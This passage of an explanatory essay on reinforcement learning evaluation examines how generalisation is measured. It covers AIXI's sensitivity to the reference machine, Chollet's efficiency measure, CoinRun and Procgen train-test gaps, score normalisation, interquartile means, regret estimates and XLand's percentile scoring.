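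Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward under such weights. AIXI has the highest possible Υ as long as the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. Their version of Υ discounts rewards and is scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

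We can make AIXI fail by constructing an environment where its first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. We give this environment a weight of 0.999 and divide the remaining 0.001 among all computable environments in proportion to their old weights. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the new weights are as universal as the old ones. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts with any other action and then does nothing useful scores at least 0.999. Multiplying the old weights by 0.001 has the same effect as making every program about 10 bits longer.

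Even if the measure is left unchanged, AIXI can score badly when its own prior weights are poorly chosen. Leike and Hutter choose a policy, such as doing nothing, and give AIXI a strong prior belief that any departure from it leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows the policy as long as its expected reward stays above a small threshold, and never discovers that the belief is false. This can bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the measure's weights can be changed instead, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

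If the agent's lifetime is finite, some weights even give every policy the same score. The construction scrambles the agent's actions with every possible string of bits and weights each string equally, so the agent's choices have no effect on average. This resembles the tie between the two environments at the start.

### Replies to the dependence result

It is hard to define formally what makes such a machine perverse, even if nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to find a natural machine based on how easily machines can simulate one another, which failed because the distribution it required doesn't exist. One could instead require short programs for translating to and from some standard machine, but as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, one would then have to choose the standard machine.

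Requiring short translations between machines wouldn't exclude many bad ones anyway. With a threshold of 0.001, the machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy needs at most 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. The translation in the other direction gets longer as the policy gets more complex, so it can be short for a very simple policy such as doing nothing.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the approach for prediction, arguing that the choice of machine matters only when there is little data and that adding prior knowledge to the data largely removes the problem. A predictor eventually corrects a bad starting assumption because it sees the data whatever it predicts, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. In the environment built to defeat AIXI, more data could not help because the first action determines everything that follows.

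Another response is to make the agent explore more, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes can help with AIXI's failure to learn optimal behaviour. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts as though it were true. Exploring more improves the agent, but the measure still depends just as much on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter add that enough exploration to guarantee eventual success can include actions that the agent itself expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

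*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects any use of Occam's razor to favour simpler ones. This objection is especially strong for generalisation, because a short description doesn't make an environment common, and a robot's buyer cares how often the robot will face each environment.

The most promising defence is empirical. Bad machines exist, but perhaps ordinary ones rank real agents in much the same order.

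### Running the measure on real agents

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) introduces a practical test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. The test generates programs at random, bit by bit, until each program ends. A program of length l comes up with probability 2^(−l), so the sampling gives shorter programs more weight without computing complexities. The agent's score is its average reward over the sampled programs.

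Their reference machine runs BF, a programming language with eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that writes a random value. Each program takes the agent's action as input and outputs a reward and an observation. They discard programs that exceed 1,000 computation steps in a cycle, which avoids programs that never finish but also leaves out some environments. One bit of each program decides whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

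Legg and Veness used 10,000 samples per test for every agent except MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI that was too slow to run that many. With 100,000 cycles per episode, the agents ranked as expected. Random behaviour scored lowest, then an agent that tracks only the average reward of each action, then three versions of Q-learning (a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation), and MC-AIXI scored highest. In shorter episodes, MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learned slowly, while the other agents kept their order.

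Legg and Veness got much the same results when they changed the number of symbols on the tape or swapped the order of reward and observation. But these are small changes to a single machine. They call the dependence on the reference machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with the measure, and they describe their result as one data point. A language built around lists would make environments with list structure more common, and we can't infer from the BF results how the agents would rank under that language.

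In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave a related test to people and to Q-learning. Each environment was a small network of three to nine cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through it in repeating patterns and left positive and negative rewards. The player could see the whole network but had to work out which character was which. The researchers used 20 tests, each with seven environments and 350 steps, and gave every test to one person and to Q-learning. The people were doctoral students and staff from a university department.

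| | Mean reward per step | Standard deviation | Correlation of reward with complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.237 | 0.150 | −0.257 |
| Q-learning | 0.259 | 0.122 | −0.444 |

A player moving at random has an expected reward of 0. The difference between humans and Q-learning was not statistically significant (P = 0.506), although with only 20 people the test could easily have missed a modest difference. Both did worse on more complex patterns. The researchers estimated each pattern's complexity by compressing it with standard software.

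Insa-Cabrera et al. thought their test was not general enough to conclude that Q-learning was as intelligent as their colleagues, and noted that most of their simplifications favoured the algorithm. For example, they had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of settings on random environments. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments had the kind of simple random patterns that suit algorithms better than people.

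These explanations are plausible, but they depend on a belief about who ought to win. Legg and Veness likewise saw their agents rank in the expected order and took this as a sign that their test worked. If researchers keep a class of environments when it gives the expected ranking and revise it when it doesn't, they can't use the test to discover that the expectation was wrong. *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the anYnt project page of Insa-Cabrera's group, lists a proposal for more realistic weights called the Darwin-Wallace distribution.

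### Chollet's measure of learning efficiency

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that skill alone is the wrong thing to measure because unlimited training or built-in knowledge can produce high skill with almost no generalisation. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a chosen scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and how difficult the generalisation is. "Priors" here means what the system has before training, including built-in knowledge, rather than a probability distribution.

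For one task and one course of training, the core of the formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

The full measure averages this over courses of training and over tasks, with weights for the value of the skill attained. The three quantities in the fraction all depend on the shortest program that solves the task:

- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of that program still missing once one has the shortest program that handles the training situations perfectly. It is 0 if the training solution already solves the whole task.
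- Priors are the fraction of the solution that the system contains before training starts.
- Experience is the total amount, relative to the length of the solution, by which new data shorten what remains to be found as training proceeds.

Two robots that learn to fetch pills equally well in new rooms would have the same J(π), even if one needed much more experience than the other. Their ratios of generalisation difficulty to priors plus experience would differ. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 and both robots have priors of 0.1, the ratio is 0.5/(0.1 + 0.1) = 2.5 for a robot that needed experience of 0.1, and 0.5/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 for one that needed 0.9.

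But these numbers are invented. Like K(μ), the real values of difficulty, priors and experience are uncomputable because each requires the length of a shortest program. A researcher can observe only the skill. The choice of reference machine also matters, because a difference of 10 bits is large for a 20-bit solution. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) treats the formula more loosely, as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required, and notes that these terms can be quantified in different ways.

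*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that Chollet's definition captures the whole intuitive notion. For measuring generalisation, this objection matters less than the fact that somebody still has to choose and weight the tasks, which Chollet explicitly acknowledges. He ties the measure to a scope and recommends comparing systems with humans on the basis of similar prior knowledge. His ARC puzzle tests, of which ARC-AGI-3 is the interactive version, apply these ideas without computing the formula.

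### Fixing the class by intended use

Researchers can avoid these difficulties by choosing the environments an agent is meant for. Legg and Veness observe that even the universal measure, if it used a complex reference machine, would probably do best with one that closely resembles the real world, which would weight each challenge by how likely it is there.

Kirk and colleagues recommend benchmarks for specific problems, such as distracting backgrounds, random dynamics or rare rewards, with overall performance in each as the main result. Researchers can then also state what they assume the environments have in common. They might assume that a small set of hidden states produces everything the agent sees, however complicated the images, or that the state divides into parts that mostly don't affect one another. The lamp worked because of an assumption like these. Stating the assumption makes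 clear which new environments the score could reasonably apply to.

For a warehouse robot, the class might be all the layouts a company uses, weighted by how often each one occurs in the company's records. Small errors in the weights have only a small effect on the average score. If every score lies between 0 and 1, moving 5% of the total weight from some environments to others changes the average by at most 0.05. The class shouldn't be too narrow. Kirk and colleagues warn that testing on a single context may reward a method that overfits to it.

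Scores from this approach can't be compared across uses. If one agent scores 0.9 for warehouses and another scores 0.8 for race tracks, we can't tell from the scores which agent generalises better. A rare but dangerous layout may also have almost no influence on the weighted average, and the weights go out of date when the company changes how it works.

The more serious loss concerns environments outside the class. Let δ be the fraction of actual use that falls outside the class, and J the agent's score inside it. The agent's overall score can be anywhere from (1 − δ)J to (1 − δ)J + δ. If J = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the range is 0.855 to 0.955. More tests inside the class can't narrow this range, and the company can only guess at δ before deployment.

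## The gap between training and test scores

Even when a researcher has fixed the class of environments and their weights, J(π) leaves out the environments the agent trained on. The usual way to bring them in is the generalisation gap, which is the average return on training environments minus the average return on test environments:

gap(π) = R(π, M restricted to C_train) − R(π, M restricted to C_test).

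A robot that collects the pill in 95% of its training rooms and 70% of new rooms has a gap of 25 percentage points. This measure comes from supervised learning, where a program that has memorised its training examples does much better on them than on new ones. The gap is easy to measure because researchers only have to run the same policy on two sets of environments. Keshari calls it "the field's headline transfer metric" (*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, 2026).

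### CoinRun

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) did much to popularise the gap between training and test scores. The OpenAI group built a game, CoinRun, to distinguish agents that can play new levels from agents that have only memorised old ones. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward, and hitting an obstacle ends the episode. A program generates each level from a seed, so researchers can create as many levels as they need.

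The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent on a new level in every episode. After 256 million steps, they tested each agent on levels it had never played from the same generator. The table shows the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repeats, for a small three-layer network and a deeper one called IMPALA.

| Training levels | Small: training | Small: test | Small: gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: test | IMPALA: gap |
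|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 23.19 | 97.71 | 84.84 | 12.87 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved almost all of those levels but failed on a third of new ones. Even with 4,000 training levels, far more than earlier studies had used, the smaller network scored nearly 12 points lower on new levels than on its training levels.

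Measuring the gap also gave researchers a reason to try standard remedies for overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that such methods were rare in deep reinforcement learning because they have no visible benefit when the training and test levels are the same. With 500 training levels, dropout and several similar methods improved test scores, but making the agent's actions more random during training helped more.

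### Procgen

The same group followed CoinRun with Procgen. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes 16 games in which a generator varies the layout, the graphics, and where and when objects appear. The standard protocol for the games' easy mode is to train on 200 levels for 25 million steps. Some researchers test on all levels, as Klein, Lang and colleagues (2025) do in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Others leave out the 200 training levels, as in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026). The choice hardly matters, because 200 levels are a tiny share of those the generator can produce.

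Klein and colleagues report test returns 52% higher than those of earlier agents that also represent game states in a curved space suited to branching possibilities. But a relative improvement doesn't show how well an agent plays. Keshari gives absolute scores for three games after 25 million steps, along with the score of a policy that picks actions at random.

| Game | Benchmark's maximum | Random play, test | Agent, training | Agent, test | Gap |
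|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 64 | 1.67 | 29.98 | 27.87 | 2.11 |
| FruitBot | 32.4 | −2.66 | 26.88 | 20.96 | 5.92 |
| Heist | 10 | 3.15 | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

In Heist, the agents had clearly learned the training levels but did no better than random play on new ones. These results come from a single preprint by an independent researcher, who used somewhat different training settings from the standard ones and tested on only 100 new levels. However, Keshari notes that the benchmark's published curve for new Heist levels ends at a score of about 2, so the failure probably isn't unique to this study.

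### How the gap misleads

If the training and test environments come from the same distribution, random play has an expected gap of zero because it learns nothing from either. A weak agent can also have almost no gap. After 8 million steps in Procgen's version of CoinRun, Keshari's agents scored 5.74 out of 10 on training levels and 5.72 on new ones, a gap of 0.02. Random play scored 3.28 on the new levels.

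A lower training score also shrinks the gap, without making the agent better in new environments. In the original CoinRun experiment, the small network's gap fell by 31 points as the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000. About 21 of those points came from a higher test score and 10 from a lower training score. With 16,000 levels, the small network had a slightly smaller gap than IMPALA had with 4,000 (1.66 against 1.83), although its score on new levels was 8 points lower.

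The rule for choosing actions during the test can have the same effect. Keshari's agents assign a probability to each of 15 actions, and a researcher can either draw each action at random from these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In the game Miner, drawing from the probabilities gave scores of 7.48 on training levels and 5.93 on new ones, a gap of 1.55. Always taking the most probable action cut the gap to 0.61, but only because the scores fell to 1.21 and 0.60. On the new levels, that was worse than random play, which scored 1.17. Keshari examined the published code of eleven earlier projects that test on new levels, and found that in nine of them the code that runs the test doesn't explicitly set which rule to use.

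A test set that is easier than the training set can hide poor generalisation. Suppose an agent solves 98% of easy levels and 90% of hard ones in training, but only 92% of new easy levels and 60% of new hard ones. If both sets are half easy and half hard, it scores 94% in training and 76% on the test, a gap of 18 points. If nine out of ten test levels are easy instead, its test score rises to 88.8% and the gap falls to 5.2 points, although the agent is no better at either kind of level.

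Running random play on both sets of levels is a partial check on whether one set is easier. In StarPilot, Keshari's agents had a gap of −0.23 after 8 million steps, meaning they scored slightly higher on new levels than on training levels. Random play also scored slightly higher on the new levels, by 0.27. Subtracting the random score from the agents' score on each set changes the gap to +0.04. Both differences could be due to chance, and a level that is easy for random play may not be easy for a trained agent.

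The gap can also grow without test performance getting worse. In Heist, the gap rose from 1.54 after 8 million steps to 3.94 in the 25-million-step runs, which also used more parallel copies of the game, while the test score barely changed, from 2.88 to 3.00. The larger gap correctly indicates that the agents' gains were specific to the training levels, but someone who wants to use the agents on new levels needs only the test score.

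Kirk and colleagues defend reporting the gap alongside the test score. Benchmark tasks are often unlike real ones, so a researcher choosing an algorithm for a new problem may care less about its exact test score than about how far its performance is likely to fall after training. If algorithm A has a higher test score than algorithm B but a much larger gap, they think it can be reasonable to prefer B.

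This argument is fair when both agents play well, but it assumes that the gap on the benchmark predicts the drop in score elsewhere. CoinRun gives good reason to doubt that, because its coin is always at the far right in both training and test levels, so an agent that always heads right can have a gap near zero. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the CoinRun agent they tested kept heading for the right-hand end.

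### Small errors over many steps

In supervised learning, the training and test scores are both average errors over separate examples, whereas a return depends on a whole sequence of actions. If an agent acts correctly with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of an error-free episode of T steps is pᵀ. With T = 100, an agent with p = 0.99 completes 37% of its episodes without an error, and one with p = 0.999 completes 90%.

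If an agent's accuracy per step is 99.9% in training environments and 99% in new ones, its share of error-free episodes will be about 54 points lower in the new environments when episodes last 100 steps, and about 9 points lower when they last 10. A good agent needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a CoinRun level, so the same loss of accuracy would produce a gap of about 35 points on the shortest levels and 60 on the longest. Two agents' gaps in different games may therefore differ just because one game takes longer.

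Real errors are rarely independent, and one error doesn't always ruin an episode. A warehouse robot that takes a wrong turn can often go back. But it may also end up somewhere its training never covered, where a second error is more likely than the first. The formula can therefore be too pessimistic or too optimistic, and the error rate per step isn't enough to tell which.

Because an agent's actions determine which states it reaches, two agents that start the same level may see different parts of it. If an agent usually finishes its training levels but usually dies at the first obstacle in new ones, its test score contains almost no information about how it would handle the rest of a new level. The gap between its training and test scores would be the same whether it had trouble only with that obstacle or also with everything after it.

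In reinforcement learning, the training score can rise as the training set grows, whereas in supervised learning it usually falls because there is more to fit. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins per level, Cobbe and colleagues found that the average training reward fell from 14.04 with 100 levels to 10.36 with 1,600, but rose again to 15.15 with 409,600. They think a larger set makes agents more likely to learn skills that carry over between training levels. If so, the training score partly measures generalisation, and subtracting the test score from it removes some of what the researcher wanted to measure.

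### What a finite training set leaves unknown

Ghosh and colleagues argue that a finite training set makes even a fully visible environment partly unknown. In their clothing task, an agent sees a picture and guesses its category until it is right. The picture alone determines the correct category, but many rules fit the training pictures equally well and disagree about new ones. The researchers call the resulting problem an epistemic partially observable Markov decision process, where "epistemic" means that the missing information is about the rules rather than the current state.

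The return then depends on how the agent handles its uncertainty. Suppose that, based on the training pictures, a new picture has an 80% chance of showing a shirt and a 20% chance of showing a coat. Each wrong guess lowers the return by 1, and an episode ends after at most 20 guesses.

| Strategy | Expected wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4 |
| Guess at random each time, "shirt" with probability 2/3 and "coat" with probability 1/3 | 0.8 |
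| Guess "shirt", then "coat" | 0.2 |

The first strategy makes 20 wrong guesses in a fifth of the episodes. The third makes at most one, but has to remember what it has tried. The second is the best an agent can do without memory. If it guesses category y with probability π(y), it makes 1/π(y) − 1 wrong guesses on average before getting y right, so its expected total is

Σ_y p(y) · (1/π(y) − 1),

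where p(y) is the probability that y is correct. Ghosh and colleagues show that the total is smallest when π(y) is proportional to the square root of p(y), which here gives 2/3 and 1/3.

All three strategies get training pictures right immediately, because the agent knows the answers. The first and third also make the same first guess on every new picture, so they would have the same accuracy and the same gap as classifiers, but their gaps as agents on these pictures are 4 and 0.2.

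A policy can also be optimal in nearly every possible environment and still be a poor choice. In one proof, an agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch, for a reward of 1 in environment A and −c in environment B. If B has a probability of 1% and c is 199, always switching is the best policy with a probability of 99%, but its expected reward per step is 0.99 − 1.99 = −1. The expected reward is −0.5 for choosing at random and 0 for always staying. An agent trained only in A would have a perfect training score, and nothing in its training would favour staying.

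In these examples the gap indicates a real weakness, but a strategy with a larger gap can still be the better one. For the zookeeper robot, peeking works in 95% of both training and new zoos, so it has no gap. Map-reading works in every training zoo. If it works in 97% of new zoos, it is the better strategy despite its gap of 3 points. If it works in only 80% of them, its gap is 20 points and peeking is better. Comparing test scores identifies the better strategy in both cases.

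The problem also arises in larger games. When Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on only 50 levels of Procgen's Maze, its test return fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. They also trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels, penalised disagreement between them, and combined them so that any action favoured by one policy remained likely. With the usual 200 levels, this method got higher test returns than the standard algorithm in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth, and the gap between training and test returns was smaller in all four.

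Their analysis may explain why Keshari's agents did better in Miner when they drew their actions at random. A policy that always takes its most probable action can repeat a failing move indefinitely, as the first strategy does with "shirt", while one that draws at random eventually tries something else. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but didn't test it in isolation, and in FruitBot always taking the most probable action worked better.

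### Averaging absolute differences

The ordinary gap compares two averages, so a gain in one environment can cancel a loss in another. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, propose a version without this cancellation. They start from a reference environment E₀ and consider other environments E whose rules may differ, for example in the available actions or in what those actions do. Their absolute shift gap is

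Δ = E[|V(E) − V(E₀)|], with E drawn from p(E).

V(E) is the agent's average return over the tasks in E after a fixed number of learning steps on those tasks. Setting that number to zero gives a zero-shot version.

Suppose an agent scores 0.7 in the reference environment, 0.9 in a second environment and 0.5 in a third, and the last two have equal weight. The signed differences from the reference are +0.2 and −0.2, which average to zero. The measure uses absolute differences, which average to 0.2 and so show that the agent's performance changes with the rules.

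The absolute version counts a rise in score the same as a fall. An agent that scores 0.7 in the reference environment and 0.9 in both of the others also has an absolute shift gap of 0.2, although it improved in both. An agent that scores 0.1 everywhere has a gap of zero, just as random play can have an ordinary gap of zero. Random error in the scores also matters more, because it no longer averages out and can make the gap positive for an agent whose true performance is the same in every environment.

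V(E) and V(E₀) also have to be on the same scale. If Heist is the reference environment and StarPilot is the only other one, an agent that reached the benchmark's maximum in both games would score 10 in Heist and 64 in StarPilot, so its absolute shift gap would be 54.

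## Combining scores from different environments

Because returns in StarPilot can be so much higher than in Heist, an average of raw returns over the two games would mostly reflect skill at StarPilot. Researchers usually rescale each return before combining them:

normalised score = (return − low reference) / (high reference − low reference).

A return equal to the low reference gets a score of 0, and a return equal to the high reference gets a score of 1. The choice of references can affect which agent ranks first.

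### Choosing the references

Suppose agent X gets a return of 900 in one environment and 2 in another, while agent Y gets 500 and 9. The low reference is 0 in both.

| High references | X's scores | X's mean | Y's scores | Y's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10 | 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.70 |
| 500 and 10 | 1.8 and 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.0 and 0.9 | 0.95 |

Switching from the first pair of references to the second moves the lead from Y to X, although neither agent has changed. Dividing an environment's scores by a reference r weights that environment in proportion to 1/r. X scores 400 more than Y in the first environment and 7 less in the second, so X has the higher mean whenever 400/r₁ > 7/r₂. If r₂ = 10, X leads when r₁ is below about 571.

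The return of a random policy is a common low reference, because a return that takes no skill shouldn't earn credit. On new Heist levels, for example, Keshari's agents have a normalised score of 0.30 when the low reference is 0, but about −0.02 when it is the random policy's return.

Studies of Atari games usually use an average human's score as the high reference, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) explains. A human reference is easy to understand, but it depends on who played and how much they had practised. It also sets no upper limit on the normalised score, so an agent can score far above 1 in a game that people find hard.

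Another option is the best return that any known agent has achieved. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) compares algorithms on 59 simulated control tasks. For 48 of them, the reward design fixes the limits on the return at 0 and 1,000. The limits are hard to derive for the other 11, so Tanaka and Mahmood use the lowest and highest returns in their own experiments.

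Such a reference changes when someone trains a better agent. In the example, 500 could have been the best known return in the first environment before anyone tested X. If X's 900 then becomes the reference, X's mean falls from 1.00 to 0.60 and Y's from 0.95 to about 0.73, which puts Y ahead.

The true optimum would avoid this problem, because it never changes and a score of 1 would mean that no agent could do better. But researchers rarely know it, as with the drone-racing tracks. A theoretical limit such as 1,000 is a partial substitute, but it may be unattainable. For example, if the agent needs several steps to reach a position that earns any reward, even a perfect agent scores below 1.

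### What the averages hide

After researchers agree on the references, each agent still has a separate score for each environment. The interquartile mean combines these scores by dropping the lowest and highest quarters and averaging the rest. With three agents and eight equally weighted environments, this means averaging each agent's middle four scores.

| Agent | Normalised scores | Mean | Interquartile mean | Worst case |
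|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 in two environments, 0.8 in six | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 in all eight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.2 in seven environments, 5 in one | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Each agent ranks first on one summary. The mean includes every environment, but one very high score can make up for poor scores everywhere else, which is why R leads on it. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean partly because it resists extreme scores. The median does too, but an agent can score zero on nearly half the tasks without affecting it, and researchers need more training runs to estimate it precisely.

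Agarwal and colleagues wanted to compare learning algorithms reliably from a handful of training runs, and the interquartile mean suits that purpose. It is less suitable for measuring generalisation, because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores, where the failures are. P fails completely in two of the eight environments, yet its interquartile mean is the same as if it had scored 0.8 in all of them. Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows what fraction of scores exceeds each possible threshold. P's curve would start at 75%, showing that it failed in a quarter of the environments.

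Current papers often report both averages. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, trained simulated robots on clean images and tested them under seven types of visual distraction that were absent from training, such as new backgrounds and lighting. Their main table gives the mean and the interquartile mean of the returns, each with a 95% interval. These are four of the nine methods on Robosuite, a set of tasks for robot arms:

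| Method | Mean return | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 131.8 | 58.7 |
| SRM | 91.8 | 50.5 |
| Dr. G | 54.0 | 3.6 |
| DrQ-v2 | 41.0 | 15.7 |

VIGOR, the new method, beats the runner-up by 43.6% on the mean and by 16.2% on the interquartile mean. The abstract reports only the 43.6%. Dr. G and DrQ-v2 also rank in a different order depending on which average is used. The middle half of Dr. G's scores averages 3.6, but if both averages were calculated from the same scores and no return is negative, its top quarter must average at least 205.

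Dr. G may therefore do well in a few conditions and fail in most, but we can't confirm this from the table because it combines raw returns from four tasks. If one task gives higher returns than the others, its scores may make up most of the top quarter. Park and colleagues provide separate breakdowns in an appendix, and a reader choosing a method for a particular robot would need those.

### Worst cases and percentiles

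Q has the best worst-case score. The worst-case score doesn't depend on how the environments are weighted, and no weighted average of the same scores can be lower. The choice of summary matters in practice because an average can hide poor results. Agent B in the pick-up room averaged about 0.61 but scored 0.23 in its worst quarter.

The worst-case score becomes useless if one environment is unsolvable. Suppose we add a ninth room where a solid wall surrounds the pill. P, Q and R all score 0 there, so all three have a worst case of 0, and training cannot improve it. A solvable room that is far too hard for any existing agent has the same effect.

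Percentiles are less sensitive to unsolvable environments than the minimum score is. The 10th percentile is the score that an agent exceeds in roughly 90% of environments, so it can still distinguish between agents if 5% of the environments are unsolvable. But it also wouldn't reflect an agent's crashes in a solvable 5%. The 10th percentile also depends on how the environments are weighted, because the weights determine which ones make up the lowest tenth.

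### Regret when nobody knows the optimum

Regret handles unsolvable environments better. The best attainable return in the sealed room is 0, so an agent that gets 0 there has no regret. An agent's largest regret over a class is

max_E [ max_π′ R(π′, E) − R(π, E) ],

where π is the agent's policy and π′ ranges over all policies. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) is one of several works that look for a policy that makes this number as small as possible.

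Differences in scale affect regret too. If the optima in the first example are 1,000 and 10, X has regrets of 100 and 8, and Y has regrets of 500 and 1, so X has the smaller maximum regret. Dividing each regret by its environment's optimum gives 0.1 and 0.8 for X, and 0.5 and 0.1 for Y, which makes Y's maximum the smaller one.

Some regret is also unavoidable. In the two environments that look identical but have the reward on different sides, an agent that goes left with probability q has a regret of 1 − q in one and q in the other, so its largest regret is at least 0.5. If a class contains this pair, an agent with a regret of 0.5 in every other environment can have the same largest regret as an agent with zero regret in those environments.

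*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning can stall when a program trains an agent on the levels with the highest regret. Once the agent has reached the lowest possible bound on its regret, the program keeps choosing levels where the agent can't improve, even if it could still do better on other levels. The paper proposes a stricter objective that also requires good play on the remaining levels.

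To calculate regret, researchers need the best attainable return in each environment. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) acknowledges that this return cannot be known in general without an oracle, and uses estimates of regret to choose training levels. One estimate, positive value loss, is based on how far the agent's results exceed its own predictions. It is highly biased because it depends on the current policy, which may be far from optimal. Another subtracts the return the agent now predicts from the highest return it has achieved on the level.

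*TRACED* (2025) adds a correction to positive value loss for errors in predicting the environment's next state. If D is the size of those errors, the gap between true and estimated regret is at most C₀ + L·D without the correction and C₀ + |L − α|·D with it, where L is a constant and α is the weight of the correction. Setting α = L removes the second term but leaves C₀. Because C₀ covers every source of error unrelated to predicting the next state, a tighter bound doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

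Estimates based on the agent's own returns have a more basic weakness. Suppose a room's pill is behind a door that the agent has never learned to open. The agent's highest return there is 0 and it predicts a return of 0, so its estimated regret is 0, the same as in the sealed room. These estimates may help to choose training levels, but if used as test scores, they could miss the environments an agent finds hardest.

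### XLand

In 2021, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind faced most of these problems at once in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. They trained agents in XLand, a large family of simulated 3D worlds. A task consists of a world, a goal for each player and the policies of any other players. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is to stay out of sight. An episode lasts 900 steps, and a player earns a reward of 1 for each step at which its goal is satisfied. There are more than 10³⁷ possible two-player games.

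Stooke and colleagues wrote that "even measuring the learning progress of an agent is an open research problem". The best attainable return can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks, so an average gives too much weight to tasks with high returns. Even a sensibly normalised average can hide failures in a small part of the task space, and there was no obvious distribution of tasks to use. They also rejected the worst case, because the worst-case score can't improve if any task is impossible.

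"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" normalises scores by the best mixture of known agents, because the optimum is unknown. For a given goal, an agent's performance is its return averaged over worlds, against the combination of opponents and opposing goals that is worst for it. The reference is the highest performance that any mixture of known agents can guarantee. This is the value of a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The reference was raised during training as better agents appeared but kept fixed for the final test, so agents could score above 100%.

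They then described each agent by 51 numbers, its normalised scores at every percentile from 0 to 50. One agent is better than another only if it scores at least as well at every percentile and strictly better at one or more. By this rule, Q is better than R in the earlier example, because R's score of 5 is above the 50th percentile and so doesn't count. P and Q can't be ranked, because Q is better at the lowest percentiles and P is better at the higher ones.

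That is a reasonable conclusion about P and Q, but researchers often have to pick one agent. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous generation. They chose the best agent by participation (the percentage of tasks on which an agent earned any reward) in the first two generations, and by 10th-percentile score across tasks after that.

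The test set had 11,746 tasks, all held out from training. It combined 1,678 pairs of worlds and games with seven sets of co-players.

| | Participation | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| After two generations | 91% | 23% | 79% |
| Final agent | 95% | 82% | 112% |

Participation rose by only 4 points while the 10th percentile more than tripled. A single rewarded step out of 900 counts as participation, so participation indicates very little about how well an agent plays.

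The researchers examined the tasks in which the final agent earned nothing and concluded that all of them were impossible. For example, some required the agent to make an opponent hold an object, and in one a bug had put the object out of reach. After removing these tasks, they reported that the agent earned some reward in every remaining task. This is strong evidence of broad ability, although the researchers decided which tasks to exclude after seeing the failures. If they had scored the final agent by its worst result on the full test set, it would have scored 0.

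The median of 112% means that the agent did 12% better than the reference mixture at the middle of the distribution, but it doesn't show how close the agent came to the optimum. On another 42 tasks that the researchers designed by hand, such as capture the flag, the agent's average return was 585. No policy can earn more than 900 on these tasks, so the agent achieved at least 65% of the optimum.

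### Bounded failure on every goal

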